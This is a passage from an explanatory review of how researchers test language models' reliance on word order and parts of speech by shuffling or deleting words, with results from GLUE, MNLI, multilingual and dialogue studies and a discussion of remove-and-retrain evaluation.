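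Deleting words did surprisingly little harm as long as the nouns were kept. In the mid-range condition, keeping only the nouns removed 20% of the usable information, and keeping nouns and verbs removed 13%. Keeping only function words removed much more. The paper's abstract reports a loss of less than 15% in both conditions, both for keeping only nouns and for shuffling words within sentences. The detailed results do not support this, since the loss was 20% for nouns at mid-range and 55% for shuffling within sentences at long range.

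Keeping only the content words improved the long-range predictions compared with intact text. Deletion cannot add information in the ordinary sense, and a model given the intact text could in principle learn to ignore the distant function words. O'Connor and Andreas suspect overfitting, in which a model learns accidental patterns in its training text that do not recur elsewhere. Their model's perplexity differed by about 11% between the training text and new text. Deleting function words would leave most of the meaning while giving the model fewer accidental patterns to learn.

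They also filled the space left by the deleted words with nouns and verbs from further back. This helped slightly at mid-range (0.2%) and hurt slightly at long range (0.6%), which fits overfitting but does not prove it. Deletion might also have made the useful words easier for a limited model to find, as the theory of usable information allows. Overfitting seems the simpler explanation, because a transformer, the type of network used here, can learn to give distant function words little weight.

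### The same damage under both designs

O'Connor and Andreas then repeated many of the tests with corruption at test time only. They trained a model on intact text but sometimes replaced part of the earlier context with empty padding tokens, so the model had seen missing context in training but not shuffled or filtered context. Deleting words now had a large effect, even where models trained on text with the same deletions had lost little or no usable information. Some changes that keep neighbouring words together, such as shuffling groups of three within sentences, did relatively little harm in either design.

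This comparison builds on *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018), in which Khandelwal, He and colleagues corrupted only the test text. They wanted to know how a normally trained LSTM uses its context, and they regarded the mismatch between training and testing as necessary to the design. They described their measured losses as upper bounds, which would probably fall if the model also trained on corrupted text.

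They compared deleting a class of words with deleting the same number of words at random. Deleting all the content words more than five tokens back raised perplexity by about 65%, whereas the matching random deletion raised it by 17%. Both deletions leave broken text, so unfamiliarity alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Deleting the function words raised perplexity by about 15%, much the same as deleting that many random words.

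The most informative result on word order was that shuffling the words more than 50 tokens back did not change the LSTM's loss, although replacing them with unrelated text did. Unfamiliar input can make a model perform worse, but it is unlikely to explain why performance stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the LSTM used distant words without using their order. The transformers tested by O'Connor and Andreas benefited somewhat from word order at much greater distances. One possible reason is that an LSTM compresses all the earlier text into a fixed-size summary, while a transformer can use each earlier token directly.

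Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, used both designs on the GLUE comprehension tasks. They deleted one word class at a time and fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. The table gives their results for deleting all nouns.

| Task | Accuracy with intact text | Change, test text only | Change, training and test text |
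|---|---|---|---|
| QQP (do two questions ask the same thing?) | 91.3% | −18.8 | −7.2 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 92.6% | −21.6 | −10.6 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 87.9% | −15.0 | −10.4 |
| SST-2 (is a film review favourable?) | 94.6% | −7.3 | −5.9 |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 88.7% | −6.4 | −8.6 |
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 70.0% | −16.3 | −22.7 |

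On QQP, retraining recovered more than half of the test-time drop. That drop alone would therefore greatly exaggerate how much the task depends on nouns. On MRPC and RTE, the retrained models did worse, which could not happen if training always found the best available model. These tasks have some of the smallest training sets in GLUE, so the new models may have learned badly. On RTE, the model trained without nouns scored 47.3% on both intact and noun-free test items, below the 50% expected from random guessing. It may have given the same answer to every item. A large train-and-test drop is therefore weak evidence unless the experimenter shows that the training worked.

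Results for function words differ in a similar way. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) deleted common function words from the input of trained language models, and accuracy fell consistently. It fell especially far on BABILong, a test that scatters the relevant facts through thousands of tokens of other text. O'Connor and Andreas's results with retrained models suggest that some of this kind of drop comes from unfamiliar input. But retraining does not always remove the need for function words. In *Stop Removing Stopwords* (2026), a study of legal opinions, deleting a standard list of common words lowered a retrained classifier's score every time. The classifier worked from short phrases, and the study's most likely explanation is that the deletions broke up more useful phrases than they created.

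How a word is removed also affects the result. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) compared deleting function words at test time with masking them, which blocks the model's access to the words but keeps their positions in the sentence. Deletion harmed performance more. The study infers that the positions of function words help the model, although deletion also produces word sequences that were not in the model's training text. A comparison between models partly avoids this problem. Deletion harmed models trained on ordinary English more than models trained on variants in which function words were less reliable guides to structure. Since the deletion was the same for all the models, their different training is the more likely cause.

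### Remove-and-retrain and its critics

Hooker and colleagues damaged photographs to test methods that rank the parts of an input by their importance to a model's decision. The usual check had been to remove the top-ranked parts from the test images and see how far the model's accuracy fell. Because a model may fail on any damaged image, they proposed removing those parts from the training images too, training a new model, and measuring its accuracy. They called this procedure ROAR, for "remove and retrain". If a ranking is good, removing its top-ranked parts should lower the new model's accuracy more than removing random parts does, but many popular methods did no better than random removal.

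They acknowledged that the retrained model is not the one the ranking is meant to explain. They argued that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the removed parts were very probably informative to the original model. If accuracy does not fall, either the original model did not use those parts or other parts carry the same information.

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the second possibility with the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." A model might judge the review from "great" alone. If the experimenter masks that word and retrains, the new model can use "liked", so accuracy stays high even though the importance ranking was right. The paper's remedy is to recompute the importance of the remaining words after each retraining, so that "liked" ranks first and is masked next.

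*A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models to recognise the style of eight authors from text with either all the function words or all the content words replaced by placeholders. The models learned reliable patterns for six authors from content words alone and for five from function words alone. At least three authors can therefore be recognised from either kind of word, and retraining on filtered text doesn't show which kind a model with the full text would use for them.

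Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, object more generally that a trained model need not have learned everything useful in its data, so a new model may succeed with leftover information that the original never used. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove that a ranking can get a better ROAR score by losing all its information about the model. In their example, the input is two coin tosses and the right answer is always the first toss. An accurate ranking puts the first toss on top for one model and the second for another. Always putting the first toss on top reveals nothing about either model, but it removes the toss that decides the answer, so the retrained model does as badly as possible. In their experiments with real images, blurring the importance maps without reference to the model improved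 the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons.

This objection applies more strongly to shuffling. In ROAR, the original model influences which pixels are removed, but when an experimenter trains a new model on shuffled text, the original model has no effect on the result.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) question the argument for retraining. They argue that if a single trained model's performance drops when the experimenter changes the input, the change undoubtedly caused the drop. Asking what would have happened if the input had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

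They still see a problem with unfamiliar input, but for a different reason. Suppose a model has learned to judge whether single words are positive or negative, and the experimenter replaces a word with a mask token that never occurred in training. Because no data has shaped the model's response to the mask, that response depends largely on its random starting weights and training settings. A drop measured against it therefore reflects accidents of training as well as what the model has learned about words. This persuasively explains why a test-time drop can mislead even when its cause is certain. Experiments that alter a network's internal activity instead of its input face the same difficulty. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that such changes often put a network into states that do not occur naturally. Sometimes this is harmless,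 and sometimes it activates pathways that are otherwise dormant.

### Designs between the two

Hase and colleagues propose training one model on both intact and thinned text. For every training text, they add a copy with the same answer that keeps only 5% to 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. The test then compares the model's performance on the two kinds of text. Across six datasets, this training lowered accuracy on intact text by 0.7 percentage points on average. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, take a similar approach but fine-tune an already trained model once on inputs with random parts missing. In the test, they never remove a larger share of the input than they did during fine-tuning. Removing parts at random during fine-tuning also prevents a leak that can occur in ROAR, where the pattern of gaps may itself reveal the right answer.

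An experimenter could train a model on both intact sentences and shuffled copies of them, then compare its scores on each. Unfamiliar input would then be unlikely to explain a lower score on the shuffled sentences. But training on shuffled copies would also encourage the model to use cues that don't depend on word order, and it might start using those cues for intact sentences too. In that case, a small drop in score would reflect the mixed training more than how a model trained only on intact sentences works.

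To limit how much the model can change, Cai and colleagues retrain only its last layer on the altered inputs. This layer turns the network's internal features into an answer. The features themselves are still those learned from normal data, so the model has less opportunity to develop a new strategy. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, the procedure was about 100 times faster than full retraining. For shuffled text, it would give results somewhere between those of the two standard designs, though features that depend heavily on word order might stop working.

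None of these methods suits a language model that the experimenter can use but not train. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) instead uses a second model to rewrite the input so that it still resembles the tested model's training text. The equivalent for word roles is to swap the participants and keep the sentence grammatical. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" are both grammatical, so a model that gives the same answer for both has not used the word order, and ungrammatical input cannot be the reason.

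## Ways of shuffling words and the results they gave

"Shuffling" refers to several procedures that differ in how much of a sentence they preserve. The best-known shuffling tests of sentence understanding, from 2020 and 2021, also differ in what they count as a right answer, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

### One sentence, eight shuffles

The table shows one possible result of applying each of eight procedures to "the dog chased a cat into my kitchen". The third column counts how many of the sentence's seven pairs of neighbouring words, such as "the dog" and "dog chased", are still side by side in the right order. The last column gives the smallest number of swaps between adjacent words that would restore the sentence, which is never more than 28 for eight words.

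| Procedure | Possible result | Pairs kept (of 7) | Swaps to undo (of 28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform shuffle | my the chased kitchen a dog into cat | 0 | 13 |
| No word in its original place | dog chased a cat into my kitchen the | 6 | 7 |
| Shuffle groups of three words | a cat into the dog chased my kitchen | 5 | 9 |
| Shuffle within windows of three | dog the chased cat a into kitchen my | 0 | 3 |
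| Swap heads with dependents | dog the a cat chased into kitchen my | 1 | 4 |
| Shuffle content words only | the cat kitchen a dog into my chased | 1 | 12 |
| Swap two nouns | the cat chased a dog into my kitchen | 3 | 5 |
| Alphabetical order | a cat chased dog into kitchen my the | 1 | 13 |

A uniform shuffle makes all 40,320 orders of the eight words equally likely. On average it leaves one word in its original place and just under one pair of neighbours together, however long the sentence is. Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, allowed only orders in which no word keeps its place. This rule still permits some readable orders, since moving "the" to the end of the example displaces every word but leaves the sentence easy to read. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, excluded such orders by redrawing each shuffle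 until no pair of neighbours remained together.

An n-gram shuffle reorders groups of n words but keeps the order inside each group. In the example, "the dog chased" stays intact, so a reader can still tell who did the chasing. A window shuffle keeps the groups in place and scrambles the words inside them. No pair of neighbouring words survives here, but "dog", "chased" and "cat" still come in that order, and a reader can easily follow the sentence. O'Connor and Andreas used both kinds on long passages.

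The next procedure uses dependency grammar, in which every word but one depends on another word, called its head. "Chased" is the head of "dog" and "cat", and "dog" is the head of "the". In *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026) go through the heads from left to right and swap each with one of its dependents. The example comes from swapping "dog" with "the", "chased" with "cat", "cat" with "a" and "kitchen" with "my". Most words stay near their original positions, but the verb is no longer between its subject and object.

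Shuffling only the content words keeps the frame "the … … a … into my …". One of the 24 possible orders of the four content words gives "the cat chased a dog into my kitchen", which is grammatical and reverses the roles. Pham and colleagues produced such sentences deliberately by swapping two nouns. Sorting the words alphabetically, as Gupta and colleagues did in one condition, also reverses the roles here, because "cat" comes before "chased" and "dog" comes after it.

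### Measuring disorder

Statisticians call the fewest adjacent swaps needed to undo a shuffle its Kendall's tau distance. This equals the number of word pairs, adjacent or not, that are in the wrong order. For n words it ranges from 0 to n(n − 1)/2, and a uniform shuffle averages half the maximum. Kendall's tau distance and the count of surviving neighbour pairs can rank shuffles in opposite orders. The group shuffle in the table keeps five neighbour pairs but takes nine swaps to undo, while the window shuffle keeps none and takes three.

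Neither measure takes account of grammar, so two shuffles with equal distances can have different effects on a model's internal representations. Swapping "the" with "dog" and swapping "dog" with "chased" both count as one swap, but only the second breaks up a phrase. In *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure*, Alleman, Mamou and colleagues (2021) compared BERT's internal representations of sentences before and after reordering. Swapping neighbouring words across a phrase boundary altered the representations more than swapping them within a phrase. Exchanging two whole phrases altered them less than exchanging two stretches of the same lengths that were not phrases.

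An experimenter who wants shuffles of graded strength can use the Mallows model, which gives each order a lower probability the further it is from the original:

p(order) = exp(−θd) / Z

Here d is the Kendall's tau distance, θ sets how strongly the original order is favored, and Z is the sum of exp(−θd) over all orders, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Three words can be arranged in one order at distance 0, two at distance 1, two at distance 2 and one at distance 3. For θ = 1, Z is 1 + 2(0.368) + 2(0.135) + 0.050, or about 2.06, and the original order has probability 1/2.06, or about 0.49.

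| Order | Distance | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog bites man | 0 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| bites dog man | 1 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| dog man bites | 1 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| bites man dog | 2 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| man dog bites | 2 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| man bites dog | 3 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

At θ = 0 every order has a probability of 1/6, so the shuffle is uniform. Large positive values leave the text almost intact, and large negative values reverse it. The same θ disrupts a longer text more. At θ = 1, the eight-word sentence about the dog and the cat would keep its original order only about 5% of the time, and undoing a shuffle would take 3.5 swaps on average.

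### Results on the GLUE tasks

Pham and colleagues shuffled one sentence in each item of six GLUE tasks and tested fine-tuned versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on the shuffled items. The table gives the percentage of originally correct answers that stayed correct after shuffling, with chance at 50%. The last column gives their Word-Order Sensitivity score for single-word shuffles, which runs from 0 (no loss) to 1 (performance falls to chance).

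| Task | Single words shuffled | Groups of three shuffled | Two nouns swapped | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 50.7 | 56.4 | 71.8 | 0.99 |
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 75.7 | 85.2 | 85.9 | 0.49 |
| QQP (do two questions ask the same thing?) | 83.2 | 89.0 | 86.9 | 0.34 |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 83.9 | 89.4 | 96.5 | 0.32 |
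| SST-2 (is a film review favourable?) | 84.0 | 90.6 | 97.8 | 0.32 |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 89.4 | 95.3 | 94.3 | 0.21 |

On CoLA, the models correctly judged nearly all the shuffled sentences ungrammatical. Their accuracy still fell to chance because the scoring used the labels of the original sentences, half of which were grammatical. The result shows that these networks can detect scrambled word order when a task requires it. Gupta and colleagues found the same on MNLI, another inference task, by training RoBERTa with an extra answer, "invalid". The model then recognised 97.1% of the damaged items, and its accuracy on intact ones fell only from 87.3% to 85.4%.

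Swapping nouns raises a different problem, because whether the right answer changes depends on the task. Exchanging two nouns in a film review rarely changes how favourable it is, so the fact that 97.8% of predictions on SST-2 stayed the same doesn't indicate a fault. On QNLI, an unchanged prediction can indicate one. For example, one passage explained how long a man named Phillips managed the Apollo missions, and RoBERTa still accepted it as an answer to "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?"

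In another experiment, Pham and colleagues made RoBERTa more sensitive to word order by first training it to tell real sentences from copies with two words swapped. On RTE, its sensitivity rose from 0.38 to 0.72, but its average accuracy on intact text rose only from 72.2% to 73.2%. On QQP, sensitivity rose from 0.25 to 0.46 and accuracy only from 91.1% to 91.2%. Attending to word order evidently helps a model little on these tasks, which supports the claim about the benchmark better than the shuffling scores do.

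Gupta and colleagues measured how often RoBERTa's answer stayed the same, whether or not it was right. After shuffling, 79% of its answers on MNLI and 88% on QQP were unchanged. Reversing the word order completely, which gives the largest possible Kendall's tau distance, had similar results (77% and 87%). They argue that a shuffled sentence has no meaning and therefore no right label, so a reliable model should answer at random and with low confidence. RoBERTa's average confidence on their damaged MNLI items was 95%. The argument goes too far, because the words of a shuffled sentence are still evidence of what it originally meant, so giving the original answer is not obviously a mistake. The high confidence is harder to defend, given how often the answers changed.

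In a third arrangement, the 2021 studies trained models on shuffled text for a task and tested them on intact text. On SST-2, Gupta and colleagues found that RoBERTa scored 92.0% after this training, compared with 94.0% after normal training. On MNLI, Sinha and colleagues found scores of 87.7% and 90.6%, respectively. Keeping the words in order during task training added little, though RoBERTa, like BERT in the SNLI experiment, had already been trained on ordinary text.

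### Local and global structure

Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *Local Structure Matters Most*, tried to find out which kind of disorder harms performance. They shuffled words, subwords (the pieces of words that models take as input) and single characters in the GLUE tasks, in about fifty variants, and tested models trained on normal text. Their measure of local structure is based on how many pairs of neighbouring characters remain intact. Their global measure is the average distance a character moves, as a fraction of the text's length. Turning "The scholar is typesetting." into "scholar typesetting is The." gives a local score of 0.92 out of 1 and an average move of 0.29. Turning the same sentence into "heT cshlori sa typeesttnig." gives 0.32 and 0.04.

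The local score tracked the models' accuracy closely, while the global measure tracked it only weakly. Shuffling all the subwords of a text did about as much harm as swapping 10% of its characters with their neighbours. But "local structure" here mostly means the spelling of words. A full shuffle of the words leaves the local score above 0.9, so the lower scores come largely from variants that make words unrecognisable.

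Clouâtre and colleagues checked whether the damage came from breaking up the models' subwords, and found the same pattern in models that take single characters as input. This doesn't rule out that the damage came from losing whole words, because "cshlori" isn't a word to a character-based model either. That explanation is compatible with their own conclusion that models need enough structure to build the words, and can then solve much of GLUE from which words are present. Pham and colleagues kept every word whole and found that shuffling groups of three words did less harm than shuffling single words, which is better evidence that the order of nearby words matters.

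### How shuffling raised a score from 90.5% to 98.7%

Sinha and colleagues studied natural language inference, the three-label task of SNLI and MNLI. They trained six models on intact MNLI text, then shuffled both sentences of each test item in 100 ways. The best accuracy on MNLI was 90.5% on intact text and 98.7% when an item counted as solved if any of its 100 shuffles led to the right label.

Random guessing would "solve" practically every item under that rule. With three labels, a guess is wrong two times in three, so the chance that all 100 guesses are wrong is (2/3)^100, or about 2 in a billion billion. Even with eleven guesses per item, the expected score would be 98.8%.

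| | Intact text | Any of 100 shuffles right | Share of shuffles right, for items right when intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 90.6% | 98.7% | 70.7% |
| BART-large | 90.2% | 98.9% | 68.9% |
| DistilBERT | 80.0% | 96.8% | 77.5% |
| InferSent (an older recurrent network) | 65.8% | 90.4% | 84.2% |
| A model like RoBERTa that ignored order | 90.6% | 90.6% | 100% |
| Random guessing | 33.3% | 100% | 33.3% |

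A model that ignored word order would give the same answer to all 100 shuffles, so its score could not rise. The increase to 98.7% therefore depends on RoBERTa changing its answers when the order changes. The last column shows that RoBERTa and BART were the most sensitive to order of the four models, but the headline figure makes them look the least sensitive. Sinha and colleagues do acknowledge that no model behaved exactly like a bag of words.

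They also addressed the possibility of lucky guesses by showing that the models were usually confident when they gave the right label to a shuffled item. But confidence doesn't rule out luck, because a model that was sure of a different label each time would still pass. A stricter version of the rule requires the model to give the right label to more than a third of an item's shuffles. RoBERTa met it on 79.4% of the items, while random guessing would meet it on somewhat under half.

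The share of shuffles that RoBERTa labelled correctly is more informative. It was 70.7% for items that RoBERTa got right when intact and 38.3% for those it got wrong when intact but right after at least one shuffle. These figures imply an accuracy of about 67% on a single random shuffle, far below the 90.6% on intact items and far above chance. On Pham and colleagues' scale, adjusted for three labels, the 70.7% gives a sensitivity of (100 − 70.7)/(100 − 33.3), or 0.44. They found 0.49 on RTE, another inference task, so the two studies' results roughly agree when the same measure is used.

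Sinha and colleagues examined which shuffles the models still labelled correctly. The models did better when more pairs of neighbouring words stayed together, but even on the shuffles that kept the fewest pairs, the transformers gave the right label 66% of the time. The transformers also did better when words landed beside the parts of speech that usually surround them, a pattern that the older networks did not show. The results also held for Chinese. On OCNLI, a Chinese inference dataset, RoBERTa scored 78.4% on intact text, and for the items it got right, it also gave the right label for 72.6% of the shuffles.

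### How people did

Sinha and colleagues had two experts on the inference task label 200 shuffled MNLI pairs, using only shuffles that RoBERTa had labelled correctly. RoBERTa's score on this set was therefore 100% by design, while the experts scored 58.1% and 37.8%. Half of the pairs came from items that RoBERTa got right when intact and half from items that it got wrong. Sinha and colleagues concluded that people do much worse than RoBERTa, but RoBERTa's average over all shuffles of such a mixture would be about 54.5%, between the two experts' scores. The paper doesn't report the experts' scores on the intact pairs, so how much shuffling lowered their accuracy is unknown.

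Gupta and colleagues asked crowdworkers to try to reconstruct 450 damaged inference items and then label them. The workers chose the original label for 35% of the damaged items, close to chance, compared with 77% of intact ones. But only three of the nine kinds of damage just changed word order. The others deleted, repeated or replaced words or substituted a different sentence, so the 35% doesn't measure performance on shuffled text alone. People can do much better when the words are more informative, as Akula and colleagues found with shuffled referring expressions.

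### Languages with freer word order

Of the six orders of "dog bites man", one keeps the meaning, one reverses it and the other four are not normal English sentences. *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models* (Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues, 2026) gives the Czech sentence "Robot maluje kočku" ("the robot paints the cat"), in which the ending of "kočku" marks the cat as the object. All six orders of this sentence are acceptable and have the same core meaning. Shuffling it can change the emphasis but not who paints whom, so a model that gave the same answer to all six orders might be using the endings perfectly or ignoring grammar altogether. An experimenter would have to change the endings to test whether the model uses them to identify subject and object.

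Inflected languages may also have fewer words to shuffle. The Finnish sentence from Kulmizev and Nivre about the dog and the cat has four words and only 24 orders, while its English translation has eight words and 6,720 distinct orders, few of them grammatical. Many shuffling methods also assume that spaces separate words, which is not true of some languages. According to *Local Structure Matters Most in Most Languages* (2022), this assumption limits the methods' use across languages.

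Feldman and colleagues tested two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, in five languages. They hid one content word in each sentence, damaged the rest and checked whether the model could predict the exact missing word. The models had no training on damaged text. The table gives XLM-R's accuracy on about 300 sentences per language, with the share of words that changed position in brackets.

| Language | Intact | All words shuffled | Content words shuffled | Heads swapped with dependents |
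|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.3% | 0.6% (91%) | 16.6% (16%) | 7.9% (46%) |
| Chinese | 32.5% | 2.5% (95%) | 15.0% (27%) | 11.0% (48%) |
| German | 33.8% | 1.3% (91%) | 19.5% (17%) | 16.8% (34%) |
| Spanish | 33.8% | 1.3% (95%) | 17.5% (20%) | 10.0% (45%) |
| Russian | 29.3% | 1.3% (94%) | 14.7% (27%) | 7.8% (57%) |

Fully shuffling the words destroyed almost all of the models' ability to find the missing word, even in Russian, where case endings still mark grammatical roles. The results differ from those on GLUE mostly because the task is different. A GLUE classifier only has to choose between two or three labels, but here the model has to produce one exact word, and shuffling moves the gap away from the words that would have constrained it. Unfamiliar input may also account for some of the loss.

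Feldman and colleagues suggest that German endings and function words reduce the effect of swapping heads with dependents. But this procedure also moved the fewest words in German, which may be enough to explain the weaker effect. In English it moved nearly three times as many words as the content-word shuffle, so the fact that it did more harm there does not show that heads matter more.

They also replaced every word, including the word to be found, with its dictionary form. This hardly affected Chinese, which has little inflection, but lowered XLM-R's accuracy in Russian from 29.3% to 12.6%. Endings therefore matter to the task. These results can't show whether endings matter more when word order is missing, because a full shuffle alone had already brought accuracy close to zero.

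Mayer Martins and colleagues avoided unfamiliar input by training small models from scratch on shuffled text. They took European Parliament speeches in ten languages and shuffled them using the Mallows model with 28 values of θ. For each sentence length, they drew one order and applied it to every sentence of that length. Such a shuffle loses almost no information, since anyone who knew the rule could undo it. They measured surprisal, the average log loss in predicting each next subword.

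Surprisal was highest near θ = 0 in all ten languages. Reversed text was almost as easy to learn as normal text, so learning depended much more on a regular order than on the natural one. The models predicted from left to right without access to the sentence's length, which made the rule hard to use and may have raised surprisal for irregular orders.

The five languages with relatively free word order, including Czech and Finnish, were no more robust as a group than the five with fixed order, including English and French. With five languages in each group, the comparison could have detected only a large difference. Vocabulary statistics, such as how much of the text the most common words cover, predicted total surprisal better than word-order freedom did. They explained an average of 79% of the variation between languages at a given θ, compared with 65% for the division into free and fixed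 order. These percentages don't cover the increase in surprisal that shuffling caused.

Shuffling subwords raised surprisal more than shuffling whole words did. A model may split the Czech verb "maluje" into "ma" and "luje", and shuffling these pieces separately destroys the word as well as the order. The difference was especially large in the Baltic, Slavic and Uralic languages, whose words tend to consist of more pieces. A comparison based on shuffled subwords would therefore make these languages seem more dependent on word order than they are.

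## Keeping only certain parts of speech

Unlike shuffling, a part-of-speech filter leaves the remaining words in their original order, and those words often preserve some of the structure the filter was meant to remove. Some filters also delete far more words than others, which makes their scores hard to compare.

### What each filter leaves

The experimenter first runs a tagger on the intact sentence. Tagging has to come before filtering because taggers use the neighbouring words to decide, for example, whether "light" is a noun, a verb or an adjective. The experimenter then chooses which categories to keep and removes the rest. Here is what the common filters do to "the blue bike behind the red car":

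| Words kept | Result | Hypothesis under test |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | bike car | The names of the objects are enough |
| Nouns and adjectives | blue bike red car | Names and properties are enough, without relations |
| Content words | blue bike red car | The system does not need function words |
| Function words | the behind the | The grammatical frame is enough, without names or properties |

The phrase has no verbs or adverbs, so keeping all its content words gives the same result as keeping only its nouns and adjectives. In "the woman holding a grey umbrella", a content-word filter would also keep the verb "holding".

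Part-of-speech filtering is a useful test only on items where the removed words help determine the answer. If a photograph shows two blue bikes, one behind the red car and one in front of it, a model that isn't given the word "behind" has to guess which bike is meant or find some other cue.

Researchers also disagree about which words count as content words. *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* (Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) treats pronouns as nouns and "is" as a verb. Its content-word filter turns "it is in every beekeeper's interest to conserve local plants that produce pollen" into "it is beekeeper's interest conserve local plants produce pollen", dropping only four of the thirteen words. *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2019) uses a standard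 list of common words instead of a tagger and counts every other word as content. "Behind" is not on that list, so this filter would keep the one word in the bike example that expresses the relation.

### Deletion, masking and the value of position

An experimenter can delete the unwanted words, mask them or pad the text. Deletion closes the gaps and gives "blue bike red car". Masking leaves a placeholder for each missing word, as in "_ blue bike _ _ red car". Padding closes the gaps and puts the placeholders at one end, which preserves the length of the text but not the positions of the words.

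Masking removes less information than deletion. In the masked example, the two placeholders in the middle suggest that "bike" and "red" belong to different phrases. Sugawara and colleagues replaced each removed word with a marker for an unknown word, because some of their tasks required the model to identify where the answer appeared in a passage. Their filtered passages therefore still showed where every function word had been.

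Deletion hurt more than masking at test time in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, though unfamiliar input may explain part of the difference. Another experiment in the study gives a better idea of how much the positions matter, because it trained small GPT-2 models on altered versions of English and tested each on sentences with the same alteration. Each model had to give the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Guessing would score 50%.

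| Function words in training and testing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 72.7% |
| Moved from the edges of phrases to beside the word they depend on | 69.7% |
| Replaced at random by other function words | 67.0% |
| Deleted | 60.7% |

Function words add 12.0 points in total. Random function words in the right places add 6.3 points, about half as much, although their identity gives no information about the sentence. This is probably because function words tend to stand at the edges of phrases, so even a random one can show where a phrase begins or ends. Across 186 languages, the study found that the median share of function words at a phrase edge was 95%, compared with 58% for the content words it examined. However, moving the function words away from the edges lowered the score by only 3.0 points, so position does not explain all of their benefit.

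Deleting function words from the training text hurt some kinds of grammatical judgement much more than others. Accuracy on irregular verb forms fell from 89.7% to 59.1%, probably because "she has broken it" became "she broken it", so the model could not learn that "broken" needs "has". Accuracy on matching words such as "himself" to the right noun stayed at 94.8%.

To test whether a system needs the function words themselves, an experimenter should therefore mask them rather than delete them. Comparing the system's performance on the masked and deleted versions then shows roughly how much the words' positions contribute.

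### Filters that delete different numbers of words

Removing a common class of words may reduce accuracy more than removing a rare one because more of the text disappears. *NLI Data Sanity Check* reports both the drop in accuracy and the number of deleted words. The paper trains BERT on normal text from the inference task MNLI, then tests it on text with one word class removed. BERT's accuracy on intact text was 83.7%.

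| Deleted class | Words deleted | Drop in points | Drop per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 81,882 | 13.9 | 1.7 |
| Verbs | 57,914 | 9.8 | 1.7 |
| Determiners ("the", "every") | 32,921 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Adjectives | 23,724 | 9.1 | 3.8 |
| Pronouns | 20,526 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Adverbs | 17,639 | 11.3 | 6.4 |
| Conjunctions | 9,458 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Numbers | 4,233 | 2.0 | 4.8 |

Removing nouns causes the largest total drop, but removing adverbs causes nearly four times as large a drop per word. One likely reason is that the tagger used here normally labels "not" as an adverb, so the filter removes it too. Deleting "not" can turn a contradiction into an entailment. It also removes a shortcut, because negation in MNLI is a strong sign that the answer is "contradiction".

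The drop per word is only a rough correction, because damage doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to the number of missing words. A better control is to delete the same number of random words from the same texts, as Khandelwal and colleagues did.

Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, included a looser version of this control. They trained systems on normal conversations and altered the earlier utterances only at test time. They then measured how much the perplexity of the next utterance rose. These are the results for their transformer:

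| Conversations | Intact perplexity | All nouns deleted | All verbs deleted | Random 30% deleted | Words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog (everyday topics) | 28.73 | +2.60 | +0.63 | +1.20 | +0.15 |
| Persona Chat (small talk between strangers) | 40.78 | +0.32 | +0.40 | +0.54 | +0.01 |
| MutualFriends (finding a shared friend) | 10.63 | +1.50 | +0.16 | +0.75 | +0.07 |

On DailyDialog and MutualFriends, deleting the nouns did twice as much harm as deleting a random 30% of the words, but on Persona Chat it did less. In MutualFriends, two speakers compare facts about their friends, so it makes sense that nouns matter and verbs hardly do. The comparison is inexact because the random deletion removes 30% of the words whatever the share of nouns or verbs.

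Sankar and colleagues concluded from such small increases that the systems use little of the conversation. However, the conversation may not have been very useful to begin with. When the transformer received only the last utterance on DailyDialog, its perplexity rose by 3.28. Deleting every noun but keeping all the other words raised it by 2.60, which is most of that increase, so the effect is large by this standard.

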